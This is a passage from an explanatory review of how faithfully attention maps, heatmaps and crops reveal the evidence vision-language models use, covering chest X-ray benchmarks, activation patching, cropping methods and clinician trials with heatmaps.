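| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 24.2 |
| MedFocus (Xiong and colleagues' own) | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 80.1 |

Relevance propagation passes a score backward through the network from the answer to the input. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Occlusion blacks out one small patch at a time and records the change in the output. RISE instead blacks out a random half of the image each time.

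Gradient-weighted attention must be marking almost the entire image, because in all three collections its recall is close to 100% and its IoU equals its precision. IoU equals precision when a map contains the whole evidence region, since the intersection is then the region and the union is the map. The method's IoU is among the higher scores for existing methods, but it only measures how much of the image the experts' boxes cover, which is about 39% in ImaGenome, 8% in VinDr-CXR and 23% in PadChest-GR.

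A map that marks nearly everything is a useful baseline. None of the other ten existing methods beat it in ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but five did in VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are smaller.

But IoU penalizes small maps. A map that marks a tenth of the image, entirely within a region that covers 39%, has an IoU of only 26%. Precision is fairer to such maps, and a map placed at random would have a precision of about 39% in ImaGenome. The single attention head reached 48%, and in the other two collections its precision was about 1.4 times the random value. So its attention favored the evidence only slightly, even though Xiong and colleagues had picked the best head for each model on 144 separate questions. Some of that advantage may come from favoring the lungs over the edges of the picture. Attention rollout and relevance propagation did worse than random placement in all three collections.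 Occlusion, which finds evidence by changing the image, had the highest precision of the existing methods in all three.

The scores also depend on how Xiong and colleagues turned heatmaps into boxes. They kept only the pixels above the 90th percentile and drew a rectangle around each connected group. A thin bright ring along the edge of the picture would become a single box around everything, which could be why gradient-weighted attention marked nearly the whole image. In another comparison, they tuned the cut-off for each method and model. Tuning helps with a badly chosen cut-off, but a rectangle around an irregular shape still includes areas the map left dark.

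For step-by-step answers, each method had to explain the whole generated text, and many did worse. For example, the IoU of Grad-CAM++ on ImaGenome fell from 30.5% to 23.7%. Different questions passed the filters in the two modes, so the longer output may not be the only cause of the drop.

### MedFocus, a method based on blacking out organs

MedFocus, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, does not use attention. It first matches the X-ray to a normal one with known anatomy, which gives rough positions for 11 regions such as the left lung and the heart. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines them. MedFocus blacks out a rectangle around each region in turn, as well as four left-right pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes:

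$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\left(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is token *t* of the output, *x* is the original image and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the image without region *c*. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the preceding output. If blacking out the left lung lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.45, then $\Delta_c$ is log 2, or 0.69. MedFocus marks the region or pair with the largest $\Delta_c$. If no blackout lowers the output's probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole image.

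Its IoU was the highest in all three collections. For step-by-step answers, it averaged about 53% in ImaGenome, 10% in VinDr-CXR and 27% in PadChest-GR.

MedFocus has a large lead on ImaGenome partly because it takes its 11 regions from that dataset, which ties findings to anatomical regions. It therefore chooses from a list that closely resembles the correct answers. On VinDr-CXR, where many findings are much smaller than a lung, its IoU for direct answers was only slightly higher than that of occlusion (14.9% against 13.6%), and its precision was lower (16.0% against 22.1%).

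MedFocus also marked each lung in about three quarters of the ImaGenome samples with direct answers. The experts' boxes covered lung tissue in 767 of those 804 samples, so a map that always marked both lungs might have scored well too. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the lead comes from measuring causal effects and how much from anatomical knowledge.

Xiong and colleagues also tried MedFocus with RadEdit in place of black rectangles. The average IoU across the collections fell from 37.8% to 32.3%. Realistic edits are therefore not always better for finding evidence, even on a benchmark built partly with the same editor. Perhaps black rectangles work better because they remove everything in the region, whereas RadEdit may leave enough for the model to give the same answer.

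### Cases that the filters exclude

MedGround-Bench cannot show whether a map would reveal a shortcut. If a model bases its answer that there is fluid on the hospital's label, the answer stays the same when RadEdit removes the fluid, and the second filter discards the case. In the remaining cases, the model used something inside the experts' boxes, so a plausible map is also likely to be faithful. These should be the easiest cases for a map, so the poor scores are stronger evidence against the maps. But a method with a high score could still mark the fluid when the model relied on the label.

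The first filter removes wrong answers, the cases where a person would most want to know what the model relied on. Xiong and colleagues exclude them because an incorrect answer has no clear evidence region. For example, a false alarm may have no box.

The filters handle redundant evidence well because RadEdit repaints all the boxes for a finding together, whereas the masks in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit sometimes covered only one of several. Findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 28% of the original ImaGenome questions but 45% of the samples that passed, probably because larger edits flip answers more often. The benchmark therefore over-represents large evidence regions, which raise the score of any map that marks much of the image.

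The edit also repaints anything else in the boxes. If a tube or wire crosses the fluid, the flipped answer shows that something in the boxes mattered, but it may not have been the fluid.

Xiong and colleagues studied only chest X-rays because no other kind of medical image had both boxes drawn by experts and a public tool for editing one region. They used yes-or-no questions because the filters need a clear test of whether an answer has flipped. Results for written reports, or for photographs with many small objects, could differ in either direction.

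A related test, from *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), uses an image editor to alter the features that a model cited as evidence in its explanation. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well the model's new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. This could catch a model that cites the fluid but relies on the label, because its answer would stay the same after the fluid was removed. The judge uses the editing instructions to work out what the picture should now show, so a failed edit could count against a faithful model.

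### Activation patching

Editing an image shows which part of it matters, but not where the model stores or uses that information. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and tests whether the output changes.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, used it to find out how models answer questions about position. In one example, the first picture shows three squares in a row, and the question asks for the color of the leftmost one, which is red. The third square is blue. In a second picture with different colors, the question asks about the third square, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the last text token's hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the output depended on the layer:

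| Layer copied | Output | What the hidden state seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing yet that decides the answer |
| 20 to 22 | Blue | "The third square", whatever its color |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The color itself |

The model seems to determine which square the question is about and then look up its color. An attention map could not show this because it displays where a token draws information from, but not what that information is. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* relies mostly on patching rather than blocking paths, because a model can reroute information around a blocked path, while a patch shows whether the copied value can steer the output.

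#### Causal tokens and the target region

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied patching to single image tokens in the vision encoder. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and used descriptions such as "the lady with the blue shirt" for which people had drawn a box around the target. Each measurement takes three runs:

- In the clean run, the model receives the original picture.
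- In the corrupted run, it receives the picture with noise added.
- In the patched run, it receives the noisy picture, but one token at one layer gets the value it had in the clean run.

The causal contribution of a token at a given layer is the share of the lost score that the patch restores:

$$\text{causal contribution} = \frac{P - N}{C - N}$$

Here *C* is the score in the clean run, *N* is the score in the corrupted run, and *P* is the score in the patched run. If *C* = 0.30, *N* = 0.20 and *P* = 0.25, the contribution is 0.5.

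Over 100 examples, the correlation between a token's causal contribution and its patch's overlap (IoU) with the target box was only 0.062. Kumar S and colleagues then tested six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and InternVL-2, with two ways of corrupting the image, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.09. They conclude that tokens with a strong effect are often outside the target region.

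This conclusion is less secure than it looks because a single patch is much smaller than most objects, so its IoU with the box is low even when it lies wholly inside. For example, a patch inside a box that covers 20 patches has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05. The paper's main example of a causal token with little overlap has a contribution of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, so it may well be on the target.

The correlation between contribution and IoU is also hard to interpret. Across images, the IoU of a patch that lies fully inside the box depends on the box's size. It is 0.20 for a 5-patch box and 0.02 for a 50-patch box. Even within one image, the correlation can be low when all the causal tokens are inside the box. If an image has 196 patches, 20 of them in the box, and a single patch in the box accounts for the whole effect, the correlation is 0.21. If 12 layers are pooled and the patch matters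 in only one, it drops to 0.06.

This doesn't prove that the causal tokens were on the target. Kumar S and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each layer of CLIP, and it stayed weak. Several of the tokens with the largest contributions didn't overlap the box at all, which patch size cannot explain.

Another of their results suggests a closer link. They compare two lists of image tokens, those that contribute most and those that overlap most with the target, and report how many tokens appear in both. They don't give the length of the lists, but the numbers fit lists of ten. In LLaVA-1.5, the lists shared about two tokens on average, whereas two random lists of ten from its 576 image tokens would share 0.17. The other models' lists shared fewer. A simpler measure would compare the average contribution of tokens inside the box with that of tokens outside it.

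For the larger models, the paper doesn't specify which output replaced CLIP's matching score. The choice could matter, because a model that writes text has no single score of that kind.

#### A background token can carry information about the object

Even if some of the strongest tokens lie outside the box, that wouldn't show that the model relied on the background. A background token can hold information from elsewhere in the picture, as Luo and colleagues' encoder sinks do.

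Cui and colleagues found a more widespread example. They trained probes on the tokens of objects to predict whether an object was first, second or third in the row, and then applied the probes to the rest of the image. The probes gave consistent predictions on background tokens too, in strips that lined up with the nearest object. The models apparently use this information, because strengthening it in all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers to questions about positions in ordinary photographs.

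Patching a token therefore shows that its contents matter, but they may have come from elsewhere in the picture. To find out where, researchers have to edit the picture before it enters the encoder. Patching the earliest layers, where little information has moved between tokens, would be a partial substitute.

### Heads that help and heads that mislead

Wang and colleagues combined image edits with tests of the model's components. Their method, V-SEAM, changes an object, an attribute such as color, or a relation such as "holding". One program outlines the region and another repaints it. People checked the results and discarded about 10%. The edits disturb the rest of the picture less than masking does. For questions about color, the similarity between the vision encoder's features for the original and changed images was 0.92 after an edit and 0.60 after masking, where 1 means no change.

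To find out which attention heads matter, they replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They call a head positive if right answers became less likely without it, and negative if correct answers became more likely on questions the model had gotten wrong. Only then did they check where the ten strongest heads of each type directed their attention:

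| Share of attention inside the object's box | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive heads, questions about animals | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| Negative heads, questions about animals | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Positive heads, questions about actions | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Negative heads, questions about actions | 15.6% | 13.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that attention can reveal what a model uses. Wang and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the answer, not by where they attended, and found that the helpful ones attended to the object. The figures for LLaVA are easier to interpret than those for InstructBLIP, which condenses the picture into a few vectors that don't each stand for a patch. A figure for randomly chosen heads and the size of the boxes would have helped.

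The effects on accuracy were moderate. Removing the ten positive heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Removing the ten negative heads raised it to 88.5%, but that gain is probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads using the same questions. Strengthening the positive heads and weakening the negative ones raised accuracy by less than two points on POPE, a benchmark they had not used to choose the heads.

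These are only a few of LLaVA's 1,024 heads. The usual heatmap averages the helpful heads with the misleading ones and those that hardly matter. Finding the helpful ones takes the same kind of intervention that a heatmap is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

A model's answer can reveal what it used when the picture contradicts the model's general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. Five models were asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The answer "blue" means the model used the picture, and "red" means it used what it learned in training.

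The models answered the first question well. On the second, they often gave the color in the picture, and their accuracy was between 18% and 56%. When the picture showed the usual color, they were right more than 90% of the time, so they knew it. A heatmap highlighting the strawberry would have been faithful for the wrong answers, because the models based them on the picture, even though they should not have used it.

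Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the heads that determine which of the two sources a model uses. For each model, they used only the pictures for which it answered both questions as expected (73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model). They kept the picture fixed and patched each head's output at the last token from one question's run into the other's. Between 8 and 24 heads per model had a strong effect. Disabling them together changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual color to the color in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the color in the picture. They conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

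The heads may partly respond to the wording of the question, because the runs differed only in the words "here" and "usually". So Lietzow and colleagues also kept the question fixed and changed the picture. Disabling the heads found this way changed between 2% and 41% of the answers about the picture, depending on the model, which suggests that using the picture also depends on particular heads in some models, though less strongly. They also tested other conflicts, such as a snowplow clearing sand, on 17 to 33 examples per model, and found most of the original heads again, with smaller effects.

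The attention weights of these heads showed the source of the answer in some models but not in others. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads put an average of 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the model answered from the picture than when it answered from knowledge. In PaliGemma, they put 50% to 90% of their attention on the image in both cases, with almost no difference on average. PaliGemma's heads affected the answer just as much, but through the information they drew from the tokens they attended to.

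## Cropping or highlighting where the model looked

If an attention map shows where the evidence is, a program can use the map to find that part of the picture and show it to the model again. Several groups have done this without retraining the model, and accuracy usually rises.

### Cropping the most-attended area

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, first tested how the size of the evidence affects accuracy. They drew boxes around the answers in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 39% when the answer took up less than 0.5% of the picture and 51% when it took up at least 5%. The researchers then cropped a square around each answer, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original picture. LLaVA's score on the small answers rose to 70%, and the score of GPT-4o, a commercial model, rose from 66% to 76%.

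They conclude that small size causes the errors. But a crop also shows the model where the answer is and removes other text that it might have read instead. These effects probably help too, because the crops raised LLaVA's score even on the large answers, from 51% to 57%.

To crop without human help, they used the model's own attention:

1. Record the attention from the position where the answer starts to each image token, averaged over heads.
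2. Divide it by the attention the same patch receives when the prompt is "Write a general description of the image."
3. Slide windows of several sizes over the resulting map and find the best position for each size. Choose the window whose total stands out most from those of neighboring positions.
4. Enlarge that part of the picture and add its tokens after the original image tokens.

The second step suppresses visual sinks. A sink that receives 0.20 of the attention under both prompts gets a value of 1, while a patch whose share rises from 0.004 to 0.02 gets 5.

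A second version weights attention by its gradient instead, and a third uses only the gradient of the answer with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing crops with other models, namely CLIP alone or CLIP combined with a program that finds objects (YOLO) or outlines them (SAM). These are the scores on TextVQA:

| How the crop was chosen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
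| No crop | 47.8 | 33.5 |
| CLIP | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| YOLO and CLIP | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| SAM and CLIP | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Pixel gradients | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| Attention relative to the general prompt | 55.2 | 45.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 45.7 |

The other models' crops serve as a partial control, since the study has no random crops. They added less than two points to LLaVA's score, so most of its gain from attention depended on choosing the right place. In InstructBLIP, they produced up to half of the gain. Human crops still did much better, raising LLaVA's score from about 47% to 64% across all sizes.

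The largest gain was on V\*, where LLaVA went from 42.4% to 62.3%. LLaVA shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which can erase the tiny objects in V\*'s large photographs. So the researchers split each photograph into blocks, made a map for each block and joined the maps together. With a single map of the whole photograph, accuracy was only 47.6%. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from maps of enlarged blocks, which can't show where the model looked for its first answer because it hadn't received those blocks yet.

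### Highlighting the evidence

Liu and colleagues, who found attention on the evidence even when answers were wrong, kept the whole picture and darkened the parts that received little attention. They first used about 100 examples with marked evidence to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched it. For each new question, they average the attention in these layers. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as every neighboring patch, they replace its value with the neighbors' average, which should remove many isolated sinks. They then blur the map so that it has no hard edges and multiply the brightness of each pixel by

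$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde{e}$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is the value of the smoothed map at that pixel. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a pixel with a value of 0 keeps half its brightness and one with a value of 1 keeps all of it. The model then answers the question from the altered picture.

Eight models answered the same kinds of questions about text in images. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points, with an average of 5.7. Just telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed that share by less than one point.

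For four of the eight models, however, the map came from a different model. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 caused memory problems, so Liu and colleagues used maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The 11.1-point gain for LLaVA-NeXT-7B is therefore not evidence about LLaVA-NeXT's own attention. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which used their own maps, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

Testing a random mask would show how much of this gain depends on highlighting the right place. The closest comparison is an earlier method that makes a mask from the last layer's attention. In Gemma-3-27B, that attention separated evidence from other patches poorly (an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.81 for Liu and colleagues' map), yet the mask raised accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for theirs. In Gemma-3-4B, a last-layer map that was no better than chance added only 1.3 points, compared with 4.6.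 Location seems to explain only part of the gain. The look of the altered picture also matters, since leaving out the smoothing lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, about twice as much as leaving out the selection of layers.

### Adding a crop when the model is uncertain

Zhang, Martin and colleagues combined cropping with their method for removing sinks. They removed the sinks in a separate run that only produced the attention map, so the model that wrote the answer was unchanged. They selected the window that received the most attention in two layers near the middle of the model. The window was one third of the picture's width and one third of its height.

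The model then starts to reason in text, and a program measures the entropy of the probabilities for each next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and three give 1.10. The first time the entropy exceeds 1 after at least 32 tokens, the program inserts a crop from the original file and the words "Looking at this region again," and the model continues. The program does this at most once per question.

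They tried the method with ten models on four benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 combinations, and the average change over all 40 was a gain of 4.3 points. The mean gain was 5.0 points across V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench, which ask about small details in large pictures, and 2.1 points on the more varied MME-RealWorld-Lite. On V\* and HR-Bench, the crop corrected 1,997 wrong answers but made 1,181 right answers wrong.

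The experiments don't show that the timing of the crop matters. For six of the ten models, the program inserted a crop for more than 90% of the questions on every benchmark, and the researchers did not compare this with inserting one every time or at a random moment.

They tested whether the crop's location matters by repeating the runs with crops chosen from the original maps. In Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the crop contained the center of the target in 22% of cases with the original map and 90% with the cleaned one. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Pixtral-12B, the models with the strongest sinks, crops from the original maps raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points over the four benchmarks, and crops from the cleaned maps raised it by about 3.5. Crops from the original maps were usually in the wrong place in these models, which makes this comparison close to a random-crop control, so most of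 the gain evidently came from cropping the right area.

Some of the gain also came from extra detail. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 12.8 million pixels in these tests. A typical V\* photograph has 3.4 million pixels and fits within that limit, but a typical picture from the 8K version of HR-Bench has 39 million and does not. The three Qwen3-VL models gained 3.1 to 5.1 points on the 8K pictures and 1.6 to 3.7 on V\*. Only the gains on the 8K pictures were statistically significant, although V\* has few questions, which makes small gains hard to detect.

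### What a gain in accuracy proves

If crops from an attention map help more than crops from elsewhere, the map must contain information about where the evidence is. But this doesn't show that the model used that evidence for its first answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the name of a shop in a photograph. The model's attention is on the sign, but the letters are too small to read, so it guesses "Bakery" from the bread in the window. Given a crop of the sign, it reads the name correctly. The attention map highlighted the sign, but the first answer came from the bread, so the map was a plausible explanation of that answer but not a faithful one.

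Cropping or highlighting can raise accuracy only by correcting answers the model first got wrong. The gain suggests that the model had used the evidence incompletely or that the encoder had received the picture at too low a resolution. A crop from the original file can fix either problem. Highlighting adds no pixels, so Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence of incomplete use. To separate the two explanations, researchers could enlarge a crop from the shrunken picture the model had already received. If that helped as much as a crop from the original file, missing detail would not explain the gain.

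### Models that choose their own crops

Some newer models crop pictures while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of an area, a program returns an enlarged crop, and the model continues with both pictures available. Unlike a heatmap, the crop records an action, so an observer can see exactly what the model requested and received without choosing a layer or head. But the crop doesn't prove that the model used that area to decide, because the model may have settled on an answer before the crop arrived, and it can still use the original picture.

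In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the crops of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They randomly moved and resized each box until it barely overlapped with the original, and kept the model's written reasoning the same. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

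| Model and benchmark | Wrong crop | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\* | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V\* | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −0.6 | −3.2 |

None of the changes from wrong crops was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models largely ignore their crops and rely on the text. But the comparison is biased toward finding an effect of the text, because GPT-4o's mistakes pointed to a specific wrong option, while a misplaced crop only lacked the evidence. A crop of a similar object in the wrong color would be a fairer comparison. Keeping the text fixed can also hide the crops' effect, since the text may already state what the model read from an earlier crop.

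Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, let the models react. They returned a random crop of the same shape every time a model requested one, and the model wrote the rest of its reasoning with that crop. These are the results on V\*:

| Model | No crops | Its own crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
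| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The crops made almost no difference for DeepEyes, which agrees with the earlier study. But DeepEyes scored just as well without crops, so it hardly needed them for these questions.

The last three models did far worse with random crops than with none, so the loss of useful evidence can't explain the whole drop. Their reasoning often includes remarks that the crop doesn't match the request, followed by more requests. Mini-o3 reached its request limit in 84.8% of the runs. When the researchers made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered only partly. The content of the crops affected what these models did next, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much evidence they normally take from a crop.

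#### The effect of a single crop

To measure that more directly, Wang and colleagues stopped the model after one crop and read its probabilities for the answer options. They subtracted the probability of the strongest wrong option from that of the correct one, which gives the gap *g*. The visual evidence gain is then

$$\text{VEG} = g_{\text{own crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}}$$

Suppose the gap is 0.30 before the crop, 0.85 after the model's own crop and 0.50 after a random one. The visual evidence gain is the difference between the two crops, 0.35. The other 0.20 of the increase also occurs with a random crop.

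In DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 with its own crops and 0.359 with random ones, so most of the increase didn't depend on what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.200 with its own crops and 0.001 with random ones. Its own crops mattered mainly when its confidence was lower beforehand. In 64% of cases, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop, and the average visual evidence gain was about zero. In the remaining cases, the average gain was 0.55.

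Wang and colleagues also sorted whole runs by how well the model used its crops. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the 21% of runs they call calibrated accounted for the entire 6.9-point advantage of cropping over answering directly. Part of this result follows from their definition of a useful crop, which is one that moves the model toward the correct answer.

#### Replacing one crop or all of them

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) replaces only the first crop, with either a correct crop of the target or a random, gray or black image. Four people then judged whether the model's output described the target as visible in that image, without knowing which kind of image the model had received. After a bad first crop, one model usually zoomed in again, found the target in the real picture and answered. An unchanged final answer doesn't prove that the model made no use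 of the bad crop, because a later crop may have supplied the missing evidence.

Crops clearly mattered in *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of searches through crowded scenes. GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of its questions correctly with normal crops, 12.7% with pixelated crops, 11.3% with blurred ones and 8.3% with black ones. Pixelated and blurred crops still show the rough content of the scene, so the model must have depended on fine detail. As with Mini-o3, part of the drop could be a reaction to faulty crops. Testers can run this kind of test without access to a model's parameters if they control the program that returns the crops.

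#### Training models to use their crops

Both studies of DeepEyes suggest that training may be why models ignore their crops. Developers often reward a correct answer, and sometimes the use of a crop, without checking whether the crop contributed to the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained a model with an extra reward for small crops that were enough for another model to answer the question. This reward made the crops much more informative. GPT-4o judged that 76% of them contained enough information to answer the question on V\*, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. But the reward didn't require the model to use its crops, and replacing them lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points on V\* and by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two versions of HR-Bench.

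## Do heatmaps help people catch a model's mistakes?

Developers often show a heatmap next to a model's answer to help a person decide whether to accept it. The map helps if people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. To measure this, a trial must include wrong answers and a comparison group that sees the same answers without the map.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Accepting wrong advice this way is called over-reliance. US regulators have asked developers to make their models' logic visible, hoping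 that clinicians will then spot the flaws.

### Clinicians working with a biased model

In a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help people catch a model's mistakes. The trial used image models older than today's vision-language models, so its results are mainly evidence about how people read heatmaps.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged the first two cases without AI help. For the next six, they also saw a model's ratings of the X-ray for the three diseases. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in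 three of these cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. A heatmap accompanied the ratings for 226 clinicians but not for the other 231.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs.

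The trial reports changes from a shared baseline, which give these accuracies:

| Help | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points of accuracy when they used the biased model without heatmaps, mostly because they diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. Adding heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even at the top of that interval, they would have recovered less than two thirds of the loss.

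Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaws in the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. Radiologists might have noticed more, but the trial tested the clinicians who make treatment decisions. Each clinician also saw the biased model in only three cases, so they had little chance to recognize a pattern.

### Marked regions and comparison pictures

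In another trial, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId. Radiologists had written its advice and prepared its explanations. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

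| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a comparison picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box was clearly better when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses in each group were wrong, and the trial had too few of these cases to detect a moderate difference between the groups.

Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without checking it. But their measure divides agreement by time, so a box could score higher just because it takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. The physicians' confidence and their ratings of the advice did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so asking them which one influenced them more probably would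 not have revealed the effect.

Every physician in this trial got some kind of explanation, so the trial cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared X-rays with and without marked regions, and its title reports a benefit for physicians who were not experts in the task. However, all the advice in that second trial was correct, so it could not measure over-reliance.

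### Heatmaps next to written explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge chest X-rays with help from a vision-language model, which suggested a finding and wrote an explanation for it. Most participants had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the suggestion, 20 with the suggestion and a heatmap, 20 with the suggestion and the written explanation, and 20 with all three. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, applied to the model's image encoder. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays.

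Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people with only the written explanation did worst, 6.2 points below those with only a heatmap and 7.3 points below those with both. The heatmap seems to have counteracted some of the effect of fluent text. Yet participants liked the heatmaps least, and they judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, although the classifier was the same. This lower opinion may have made them less willing to accept its wrong suggestions.

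Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The effect of the explanations depended heavily on these ratings, which do not measure faithfulness. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a highly rated map came with wrong advice or a poorly rated map came with correct advice. When the rating matched the correctness of the advice, a heatmap and text together improved accuracy (by 4.3 points in one passage of the paper and 6.3 in another).

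So a heatmap helps people catch a mistake if it looks wrong when the model is wrong. But in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, the map marked the correct region for at least 74% of the wrong answers. If other models behave similarly, most of the wrong answers doctors see will come with good maps, which is one of the combinations that lowered accuracy.

### What clinicians like and what helps them

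Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Most used heatmaps or similar methods, and about two thirds had ten clinicians or fewer. Of the 22 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians found the explanations useful in practice, 20 reported positive results. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found that explanations helped, two found that they made the problem worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In both studies with positive results, researchers had designed the explanations to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting contrasting ones.

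Two of the stronger studies in the review suggest that heatmaps add little benefit beyond the model's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating real patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

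### Unfaithful maps and misread maps

A heatmap can fail to expose a mistake because it is unfaithful. For example, it may highlight the lung when the model relied on a hospital's label, and even a careful reader could not then discover the label from the map. A faithful heatmap can also fail if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it, or none. The age model in Jabbour's trial looks like a case of misreading, since the heatmap highlighted the bones, which are a plausible source of information about age. Better heatmaps would fix unfaithfulness but would not necessarily prevent misreading.

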